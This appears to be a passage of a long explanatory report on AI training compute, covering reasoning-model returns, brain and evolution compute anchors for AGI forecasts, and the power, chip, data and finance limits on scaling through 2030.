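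Results for individual models support the view that the new methods matter. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, less than four weeks later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, as much as non-reasoning models gained in an average year. But the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google released in January 2025 scored only one point more than the original, a difference well within the margin of error. Grok 4 scored three points less than GPT-5, which probably used far less training compute.

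The trend of fivefold growth per year leaves out trial runs and the compute that models use while answering. It may also have changed since 2024 without outsiders knowing, because leading developers are secretive. The index is therefore not enough to establish how much of the recent progress came from other uses of compute and how much from better ideas, or to conclude that compute has stopped mattering.

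### Whether the newer methods give less for the compute

GPT-4.5 scored higher on the index than any earlier non-reasoning model, but its disappointing reception seemed to confirm the headlines about the end of scaling that had appeared by late 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI itself had found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. The disappointment had much to do with timing, since o1 had already scored five points more with a cheaper method.

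Sceptics can make a similar argument about reinforcement learning, because scaling it up adds little to total compute only while it is small. If it begins at 1% of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, it equals pre-training after eight months. Tripling it at the start raises the total by only 2%, but tripling it after eight months doubles the total. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year. Longer reasoning is similarly limited, because an answer 10 times as long costs at least 10 times as much to produce, and customers have to wait for it. If the gains are also mostly confined to tasks that a program can check, a given amount of compute improves general ability less than it did in pre-training.

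The index had not slowed by the middle of 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 ten months later, the highest score rose by 12.5 points, or about 15 points a year. This is evidence against the view that reasoning would bring a single jump followed by smaller gains. But the gain per operation may have fallen, because companies were spending several times as much on compute as a year earlier, and they seldom publish how much of it goes to reinforcement learning.

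Some of the extra compute needed for longer reasoning has also proved temporary. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 141.1 in August 2025, close to the 142.7 that o1 had reached eight months earlier. A smaller model needs less compute for each token, which can offset part of the increase from longer answers.

Pre-training already had diminishing returns. Under its scaling laws, each equal reduction in the reducible loss required a larger increase in compute than the last. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected reasoning to end up with the same kind of returns, which would make pre-training attractive again. On that view, developers will move compute to whichever stage currently yields the largest gains, so weak returns in one stage are poor evidence of weak returns overall. The argument requires at least one stage to keep improving, and both pre-training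 text and good tasks for reinforcement learning could become harder to find.

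## Forecasts that compare compute with brains and evolution

Scaling laws can predict how much a larger training run will lower a model's error, but not how much compute a model would need to match a person. Some forecasters base that number on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, or how much took place in all the nervous systems that evolved before it, and then predict when experiments will use as much. The method is older than modern deep learning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

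### How much computation a brain performs

These estimates describe how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, since brains don't do floating-point arithmetic. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. According to Moravec, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14.

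The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computation for its size as the retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13, by his account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. As a check on the higher figure, he pointed to Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that speed. This supports the estimate only if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec found plausible but had no way to measure.

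The most careful estimate is by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives most weight to a count of the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. Carlsmith assumes that each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second, and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each one:

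(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 signals per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks the same range would cover learning and the process that determines whether each neuron fires. He expects the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, to add little.

Carlsmith compared this range with estimates from other methods. An image-recognition network that labels ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, uses 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. That implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he called his inputs "very made-up". Estimates based on networks that predict the retina's output are higher, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating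 motion.

Physics sets a rough upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard operations per second. Overall, Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%.

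Other estimates cover a far wider range. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists values from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s in *Brain performance in FLOPS* and warns that some do not look credible. Much of the spread arises because people were estimating different things. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its mechanisms rather than just its abilities. They put it at 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of simplified neurons that exchange electrical pulses, 10^22 for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also includes their chemistry. Eric Drexler, who compared AI programs with the brain regions that do similar tasks, put the brain's basic capacity below 10^15.

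The choice between such estimates can reverse a forecast. Dettmers (2015) likened a single neuron to an entire image-recognition network. He used the resulting estimate of the brain's computing power to argue that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration of technical progress, was unlikely this century.

### Tianhe-2 was already fast enough by several estimates

In 2013 the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 ran at 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That was more than 300 times Moravec's 1998 estimate of the computing speed needed to match the brain and 34 times Carlsmith's central estimate, but about a thirtieth of the 10^18 FLOP/s estimate based on simplified neurons. If speed were all that mattered, the two lower estimates would imply that the hardware for human-level AI existed in 2013, before the first transformer was trained.

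Carlsmith explains that a fast computer also needs software, which deep learning produces by training, or running the system a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games of Go against itself. A computer may therefore be fast enough to run a human-level system but far too slow to train one.

Tianhe-2, though, might have had enough computing power even for training. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 18 years, which Tianhe-2 could have done in about six months. By this estimate, researchers in 2013 lacked a program that learned as efficiently as a child and a way to run it on Tianhe-2's awkward hardware.

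Moravec expected supercomputers to pass his estimate by 2008, but he doubted that anyone would use such expensive machines to imitate a person. He therefore based his forecast on when sufficiently powerful machines would become cheap, which he expected in the 2020s. Hardware has since far exceeded his estimate. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 is about as fast as a brain, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

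### Carey's three milestones

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts written weeks after OpenAI published its trend, Ryan Carey (2018) asked when the largest experiments would pass three milestones that might be relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person. He compared training runs with total amounts of computation rather than speeds.

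The first milestone is the computation needed to simulate a human brain through an 18-year childhood. Carey took 10^18 FLOP/s as the median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected:

10^18 FLOP/s × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days ≈ 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Carey rounded this to 7 million petaflop/s-days, about 3,500 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's original doubling time of 3.5 months, the compute used in the largest experiment would grow that much in about three and a half years. It would reach that level at the beginning of 2022 if counted from Carey's post, or in spring 2021 if counted from AlphaGo Zero.

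A note in the post derives the 10^18 from 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million operations per second each, but their product is only 1.2 × 10^17. With that value, the milestone would be 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth as much. The 10^18 figure has separate support from Sandberg and Bostrom, who gave it for a network of simplified neurons.

The choice of brain estimate matters far more than this slip. The table applies the same 18 years to several brain estimates and compares the totals with the compute that Epoch AI or OpenAI has estimated for training runs.

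| Brain estimate | Speed (FLOP/s) | 18 years (FLOP) | A training run above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as converted by Carey | 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| Carlsmith, top of the signal-based range | 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | Grok 4 (2025) |
| Carey's median | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | None, though Grok 4 came close |
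| Emulation with cell chemistry | 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | None |

Carey's second milestone accounts for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour per game, a person would take 285 years to play that many. Simulating a brain for that long at 10^18 FLOP/s would take about 100 million petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^27 FLOP. On OpenAI's trend, experiments would have reached this level 14 months after the childhood milestone. That is about 18 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

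Carey thought that AGI might arrive either before or after this second milestone. It could come later because general intelligence ought to require more examples than one board game. But AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which first studied human games, needed about a tenth as many examples. Simulating a brain could also be a wasteful way to reproduce its abilities. AlphaGo Zero's whole training, for example, took less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute in the milestone named after it.

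The third milestone is the computation needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. Carey estimated this at 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 petaflop/s-days, far more than the trend could reach before experiments became unaffordable.

### Repeating evolution on a computer

Carey took his evolution figures from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which examines an argument that some philosophers and roboticists had made for expecting human-level AI fairly soon. They reasoned that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers with fast enough computers could also produce it by generating many candidate designs and selecting the best. Whether this is practical depends on how much computation the search would take.

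Shulman and Bostrom counted only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers don't need to reinvent cells or digestion. The main cost of such a search is testing each candidate, which means simulating its brain as it develops and learns. They therefore estimated how many neurons are alive at one time. About 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, make 10^24. They multiplied this by ten to include other animals. Modelling one neuron takes between 1 and 10^10 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. To fit a billion years into one year of running time, the computer would have to work a billion times faster than life:

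10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOP/s) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

Shulman and Bostrom printed the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but their inputs give a lower end of 10^34, which is 1,000 times higher. Carey's totals agree with the 10^34 figure.

They compared the range with Japan's K computer, then the fastest listed machine, at 10^16 FLOP/s. Bostrom repeated the calculation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* using Tianhe-2, at 3.39 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and wrote that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. At the rate he assumed, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, a century would raise Tianhe-2's speed to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP/s, just above the printed lower end of the range. His conclusion does hold for the corrected lower end of 10^34.

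At that corrected lower end, Tianhe-2 would need about 3 × 10^17 years to repeat the evolution of nervous systems, some 20 million times the age of the universe. Colossus 2 would need about 4.5 trillion years, even at its full speed with 8-bit numbers. Higher spending and lower precision have made the largest systems nearly five orders of magnitude faster in 13 years, compared with the two that Bostrom assumed. They would still have to be almost 13 orders of magnitude faster to finish in one year.

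Engineers could avoid much of the work that evolution did. Evolution selected for many things besides intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A designed search could also test a candidate on short abstract problems instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 13 would bring the lower end of the estimate within a year's work for Colossus 2, but a reduction of 5 would leave it far out of reach, so the estimate gives almost no guidance about dates.

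The evolution estimate could also be too low. It assumes that a planet like Earth usually produces intelligence after about as much trial and error as ours did. But any observer must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. If intelligence evolves on only one such planet in 10^30, a simulation of Earth's evolution would almost certainly fail to produce it, and engineers might have to repeat the simulation 10^30 times.

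Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give this possibility. One principle, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which more observers exist, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling the matter this way, with almost no evidence. Under the main alternatives, the evidence has to come from the history of life, for example from abilities that evolved independently in several lineages. Shulman and Bostrom found that this history rules out many, but not all, of the specific ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve.

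### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, combined several such milestones into one forecast in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra gave each biological quantity a probability of being the best guide to how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

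| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A model of roughly brain size, trained on tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with tasks of hours to days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with tasks of weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
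| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since they first evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that transformative AI needs more compute than any of these anchors suggests.

The neural network anchors received most of the weight and rely least on biology. They take only the model's size from the brain and get the amount of training from scaling laws:

training compute = model's speed × length of one task × number of tasks

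Suppose a model uses 10^16 FLOP/s and must practise 10^14 tasks. Training takes 10^30 FLOP if the model gets feedback on each task after one second, and 3,600 times as much if feedback takes an hour. Cotra's forecast therefore depends heavily on whether a model can learn long projects from practice on short tasks, which cannot be determined from brain research.

To convert compute requirements into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years and that hardware performance per dollar would double every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and the cost to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. For each year, the model gives the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the compute required. Her best guess was a 10% chance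 of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100.

Her spending assumption was about right, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. Her assumption about algorithms now looks too slow. Halving every two to three years means a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, while Epoch AI has used a rate of 3 times a year. But substituting the faster rate could count some of the growth in compute twice, because part of the measured gain depends on scale.

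In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One important reason was that she had reduced what the AI would need to be able to do. AI that could take over most AI research might be enough to bring about the other capabilities, and much of that research is programming, which divides into short tasks with quick feedback. This change gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute, without any new estimate of the brain's computing power.

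### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this approach to forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains, evolution and AI programs use computation differently, so there is no reason to expect the same amount of it to produce the same ability. In his view, the compute an AI system needs depends on what its designers know, and a few new ideas could reduce it enormously. He also pointed out that Moravec had used the same kind of reasoning to predict human-level AI around 2010.

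Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful as rough upper limits than as predictions. If a brain learns what an adult knows with a certain amount of computation, then some method exists that needs no more than that, and researchers may find one that needs less. This answers the objection that the processes differ, but it makes the anchors much less useful for forecasting. Beyond the limit, compute alone need not prevent human-level AI, but the limit can't be used to predict when anyone will find a method that works.

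Even as a limit, the lifetime anchor has a weakness. A neural network starts with random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of evolution, so part of the learning may have happened before birth. Moravec partly answered this objection long before Cotra's report by noting that the human genome holds only a few billion bits. That is far too few to list the connections of 100 billion neurons, so people must learn most of what they know. But a few billion bits could still describe an excellent learning method that AI researchers have not found.

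The choice of anchor depends on this disagreement, and it affects the forecast more than any other number. Using Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain performs around 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, while the low estimate for evolution is around 10^41 FLOP. Carey expected AGI to need much less than the evolution estimate, because human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm using almost no compute. The history of deep learning supports him so far, since the experiments behind the transformer and several other important ideas needed very little compute, but nobody has shown that the remaining ideas will need as little.

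### The childhood milestone after Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 88% of Carey's median milestone. The estimate is uncertain enough that the run may well have passed the milestone. Grok 4 was released about three and a half years after OpenAI's trend implied the milestone would be reached, because the largest runs grew more slowly after AlphaGo Zero. If the milestone is calculated from the 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s that Carey's note actually supports, Grok 3 had passed it by February 2025.

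According to Carey, a training run of this size should match an 18-year-old if the system also has a similarly efficient learning algorithm, similar data and similar built-in knowledge. In mid-2025, Grok 4 was better than nearly all 18-year-olds at difficult exam questions in mathematics and science, and it could write working programs. But it was far worse at some things people find easy. It solved only about 16% of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve. An 18-year-old can also learn to drive in a few dozen hours and remember the lessons. Grok 4's parameters stayed fixed after its release, so it could carry information from one task to the next only as written text.

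Grok 4's training data also differed greatly from a child's. Leading language models train on trillions of words, while a person, who also learns from sight, touch and other people, hears and reads at most a few hundred million words growing up. Language models therefore haven't met Carey's condition that the system learn as efficiently as a person, so Grok 4's mixed results don't refute his argument. They do show a weakness in it as a forecast, because almost any failure can be explained by saying that the condition wasn't met.

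Results from other models suggest that 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP is not a threshold near which abilities change markedly. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index with probably around a tenth of the compute, and leading models kept improving into 2026 without any known training run larger than Grok 4's. That figure was roughly the right size for systems with broad abilities, while the evolution estimate was off by about 15 orders of magnitude. But Carlsmith's lower estimate, which corresponds to GPT-4's generation, is just as plausible, and the record doesn't favor either estimate as the point where AI matches a person.

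## How long the growth can last

By 2018 the computing power used in the largest experiments was growing so fast that, at that rate, its cost would exceed any company's budget, and then any government's, within about a decade. The fastest growth ended years before cost could have stopped it. Slower growth then continued for longer than some researchers expected, and forecasters now ask when limits on electricity, chips, data or money will slow it further.

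### The forecasts of 2018

OpenAI gave several reasons for expecting its trend to last "several more years". Many start-ups were designing AI chips. Researchers could combine ways of dividing up the work, such as architecture search and very large batches, to multiply the gains. The largest runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away.

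In June 2018 Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the U.S. House of Representatives that OpenAI expected compute to keep doubling every three and a half months for another five years, using only proven hardware. Compute would then grow about 140,000-fold. Brockman was more cautious in his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He still expected the trend to continue, but for the five years he predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year".

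Carey called the spoken forecast bold because he calculated that companies would drop out before the five years were up. He started from the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Renting the chips at Google's public price would have cost about the same. Carey guessed that Google paid a tenth of that price, or around $3 million for the final run, and estimated the total at roughly $10 million, including the earlier trials.

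Next he needed the growth in cost. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His formula contains a slip, since the rates should be subtracted per year:

1/0.97 − 1/12 = 0.95 tenfold increases a year, or one every 1.05 years

1/0.97 − 1/4 = 0.78 tenfold increases a year, or one every 1.28 years

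He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. He set the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of national income, the share that the Manhattan Project had reached at its peak.

| Who pays | Growth in cost from $10 million | Years left, according to Carey | Years left, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company, up to $20 billion | 2,000× | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
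| The US government, up to $200 billion | 20,000× | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| The US government, if new hardware also makes computation 1,000 times cheaper | 20,000,000× | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

Carey estimated that the trend would end in 3.5 to 10 years, between early 2022 and 2028, and the correction hardly changes that. Costs were rising so fast that even large errors in his inputs would move the dates very little. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $3 million instead of $10 million, the trend could have lasted only about half a year longer. Carey presented these dates as upper bounds and noted that growth might stop sooner if AI research yielded less than expected.

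### Lohn and Musser's warning

Three and a half years later, Lohn and Musser (2022), two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the exercise in a paper that reused OpenAI's title, *AI and Compute*. They priced a petaflop/s-day at about $450 on Google's chips. If the trend held, a model would need just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. In May 2023 the cost would pass the $13 billion spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would pass the national income of the United States.

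Falling computation prices would prolong the growth only slightly. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, the last date would move to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it had not already broken.

They also doubted that there would be enough chips. They estimated, generously, that 35 million AI processors a year went into data centres. By December 2025, a model that kept to the trend would have needed all of them for three years, and ten times as many chips would have delayed that point by only a year.

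The third obstacle Lohn and Musser identified was coordinating many graphics cards. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 cards. Its developers spread the layers over 35 servers and split each layer among the eight cards in a server, so the cards had to pass results to one another constantly. Lohn and Musser considered the resulting congestion arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

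### What happened to the forecasts

The 3.4-month pace had already ended by the time Lohn and Musser wrote. GPT-3 was trained in 2020 with 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on their trend line. A lack of money did not cause the slowdown. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million to train, less than 0.025% of Carey's ceiling for a company. Even Grok 4's training cost only 2.5% of that ceiling.

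Brockman's spoken forecast implied a training run of about 10^29 FLOP by June 2023. GPT-4, released that March, was trained with roughly a five-thousandth of that. His written forecast was more accurate, though the record for compute used in a single training run barely rose between 2018 and 2021.

Lohn and Musser were right that the old pace of growth could not last, but they wrongly expected that progress would soon depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. Training compute grew about 1,700-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Engineers also managed to coordinate chips at much larger scales. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 chips.

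Growth slowed well before it reached the limits in these forecasts, then continued at a rate that budgets could support for much longer. The forecasts had all assumed that growth would continue at the same rate until it reached a limit.

### The limits for 2030, as estimated in 2024

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined which physical limits would stop training compute from growing about fourfold a year. For each limit, it estimated the supply available in 2030 and the largest training run that supply would allow. The last column shows when training runs would reach those sizes if compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

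| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | When the trend gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Late 2027 to late 2030 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Late 2028 to early 2031 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | Mid-2028 to mid-2033 |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | Late 2030 to early 2033 |

The earliest dates for reaching the power and chip limits are, if anything, too late, because supplies will be smaller in 2027 or 2028 than in 2030. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second.

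### Electric power

A run on that scale is about 5,000 times as large as the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy efficient by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would save another factor of two, and longer runs would spread the work over three times as many days. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

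27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts, or about 6 gigawatts

*Power demands of frontier AI training*, Epoch AI's later study with the Electric Power Research Institute (an American industry body), gave a similar range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030. For comparison, the United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

The largest AI sites reached about 1 gigawatt in 2026. In data collected by Pilz and colleagues, the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. If the largest sites keep growing at that rate, one will need 5 gigawatts in early 2029 and 10 gigawatts a year later. In 2024 Epoch AI thought 5 gigawatts feasible for a single campus by 2030. It doubted that any local network could exceed 10 gigawatts, its projected total for all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the biggest cluster in the United States. Power at a single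 site could therefore start to limit growth around 2029 or 2030.

Developers can get around this limit by dividing a run between regions. The 2024 study estimated that the best-supplied American company might gather 8 gigawatts for one run this way by 2030. That now looks cautious, because power is arriving sooner than expected. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. However, this forecast is the company's own plan, and about half of its capacity in 2025 went to serving customers.

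New power stations could supply more power. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that generation and related equipment would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so cost alone would not rule them out. But they take three to five years to build, so a developer who wants extra power in 2030 has to order it by 2027.

### Chips

To make an AI chip, the manufacturer mounts a processor next to stacks of very fast memory and connects them through a finely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited output more than the processors did. Epoch AI projected from manufacturers' expansion plans that the equivalent of 100 million H100s could be available for one training run in 2030, with a range from 20 to 400 million.

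Output has since grown quickly but not as fast as training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's H100. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual suppliers can still grow faster. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

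By a rough calculation, this could start to matter between late 2028 and late 2030. If xAI spread Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours over three months, it needed about 110,000 H100s, or 1% of the world's stock of AI chips in mid-2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, that share would double every year. It would reach 10% in late 2028 and 40% in late 2030, the low and high ends of the share that Epoch AI thought one developer could command. Lengthening runs from three months to nine, about the longest that makes sense, would postpone both dates by a year and a half.

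Based on these figures, chips seem at least as likely as power to be the first physical limit. Chip supply also seems tight, since the price of renting a graphics card rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### Training data

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by only half by 2030. Images, video and sound might triple the usable material. After allowing for poor quality and for training on the same text several times, Epoch AI estimated the supply at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

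The rule for language models turns that into compute. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A dataset of 400 trillion tokens allows about 5 × 10^28 FLOP of compute, close to the lower limit in the table. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, doubling the data allows four times the compute. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year therefore needs about 2.2 times as much data each year.

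*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, also projects that natural text will run out between 2027 and 2029, around the end of this decade's rapid growth. The limit applies mainly to pre-training, since reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable scores rather than more text. Models can write training text, but in 2024 Epoch AI could only speculate about how much that would add.

### Communication delay

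Even with unlimited chips, a training run has a maximum speed, because it must adjust the model one step at a time. Each step takes a minimum amount of time, since data must pass through every layer and travel between chips. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall.

As an invented example, suppose that a model has 10 trillion parameters, learns from a billion tokens at a time, and takes at least one second per adjustment. A nine-month run then allows at most about 24 million adjustments. Each uses 6 × 10^13 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the whole run can use at most 1.4 × 10^30. More chips would not raise that total, and larger batches would help only up to the critical batch size. A larger model would do more arithmetic per adjustment, but it often has more layers, which can make each adjustment take longer.

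This limit is the most distant of the four, and faster connections or new ways of linking chips could raise it. Dividing a run between regions creates a separate problem, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. Epoch AI calculated that links between sites would support runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP if their capacity followed existing trends, so it expected power to be the greater obstacle.

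### Finance

Carey's ceilings are still useful markers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest runs is growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's $490 million, the cost would reach the first ceiling, $20 billion, in mid-2028 and the second, $200 billion, in spring 2030. At the slower rate that Cottier and colleagues measured, 2.4-fold a year, it would reach them in late 2029 and mid-2032. The first ceiling no longer looks very high, since OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is $50 billion, though that covers everything the company does.

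Anthropic provides the best evidence that money will not run short soon. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced $50 billion of spending on infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly that much in loans from outside investors. About $34.5 billion pays for Google's chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years, and another $15.2 billion for five data centres.

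Lenders had little history to judge Anthropic by, so its suppliers took on part of the risk. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. Google gives similar support for the data centres. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

Rising revenue has since made such loans easier to justify. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion a year to $105 billion a year between January and August 2026. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

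Epoch AI concluded only that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence was one company's loans, most of them guaranteed by a richer company, which cannot support a much stronger conclusion. The guarantors and cloud companies have financial limits too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding, and the whole industry could slow at once if investors lost confidence.

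### A larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A company can grow faster than that stock only by taking a larger share of it, much as experiments did between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Its later estimates for five leading developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the 16 million in operation. Other companies use the rest for tasks such as recommending videos, generating images and running open models.

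The remaining room can disappear quickly:

share after t years = share now × (the companies' yearly growth ÷ the world's yearly growth)^t

In an illustration Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's stock and grow their own fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's stock instead grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the newer figure for chip sales, they reach 80% after three years, around the end of 2028. An older estimate that total capacity grows 3.3-fold a year covers growth since 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023.

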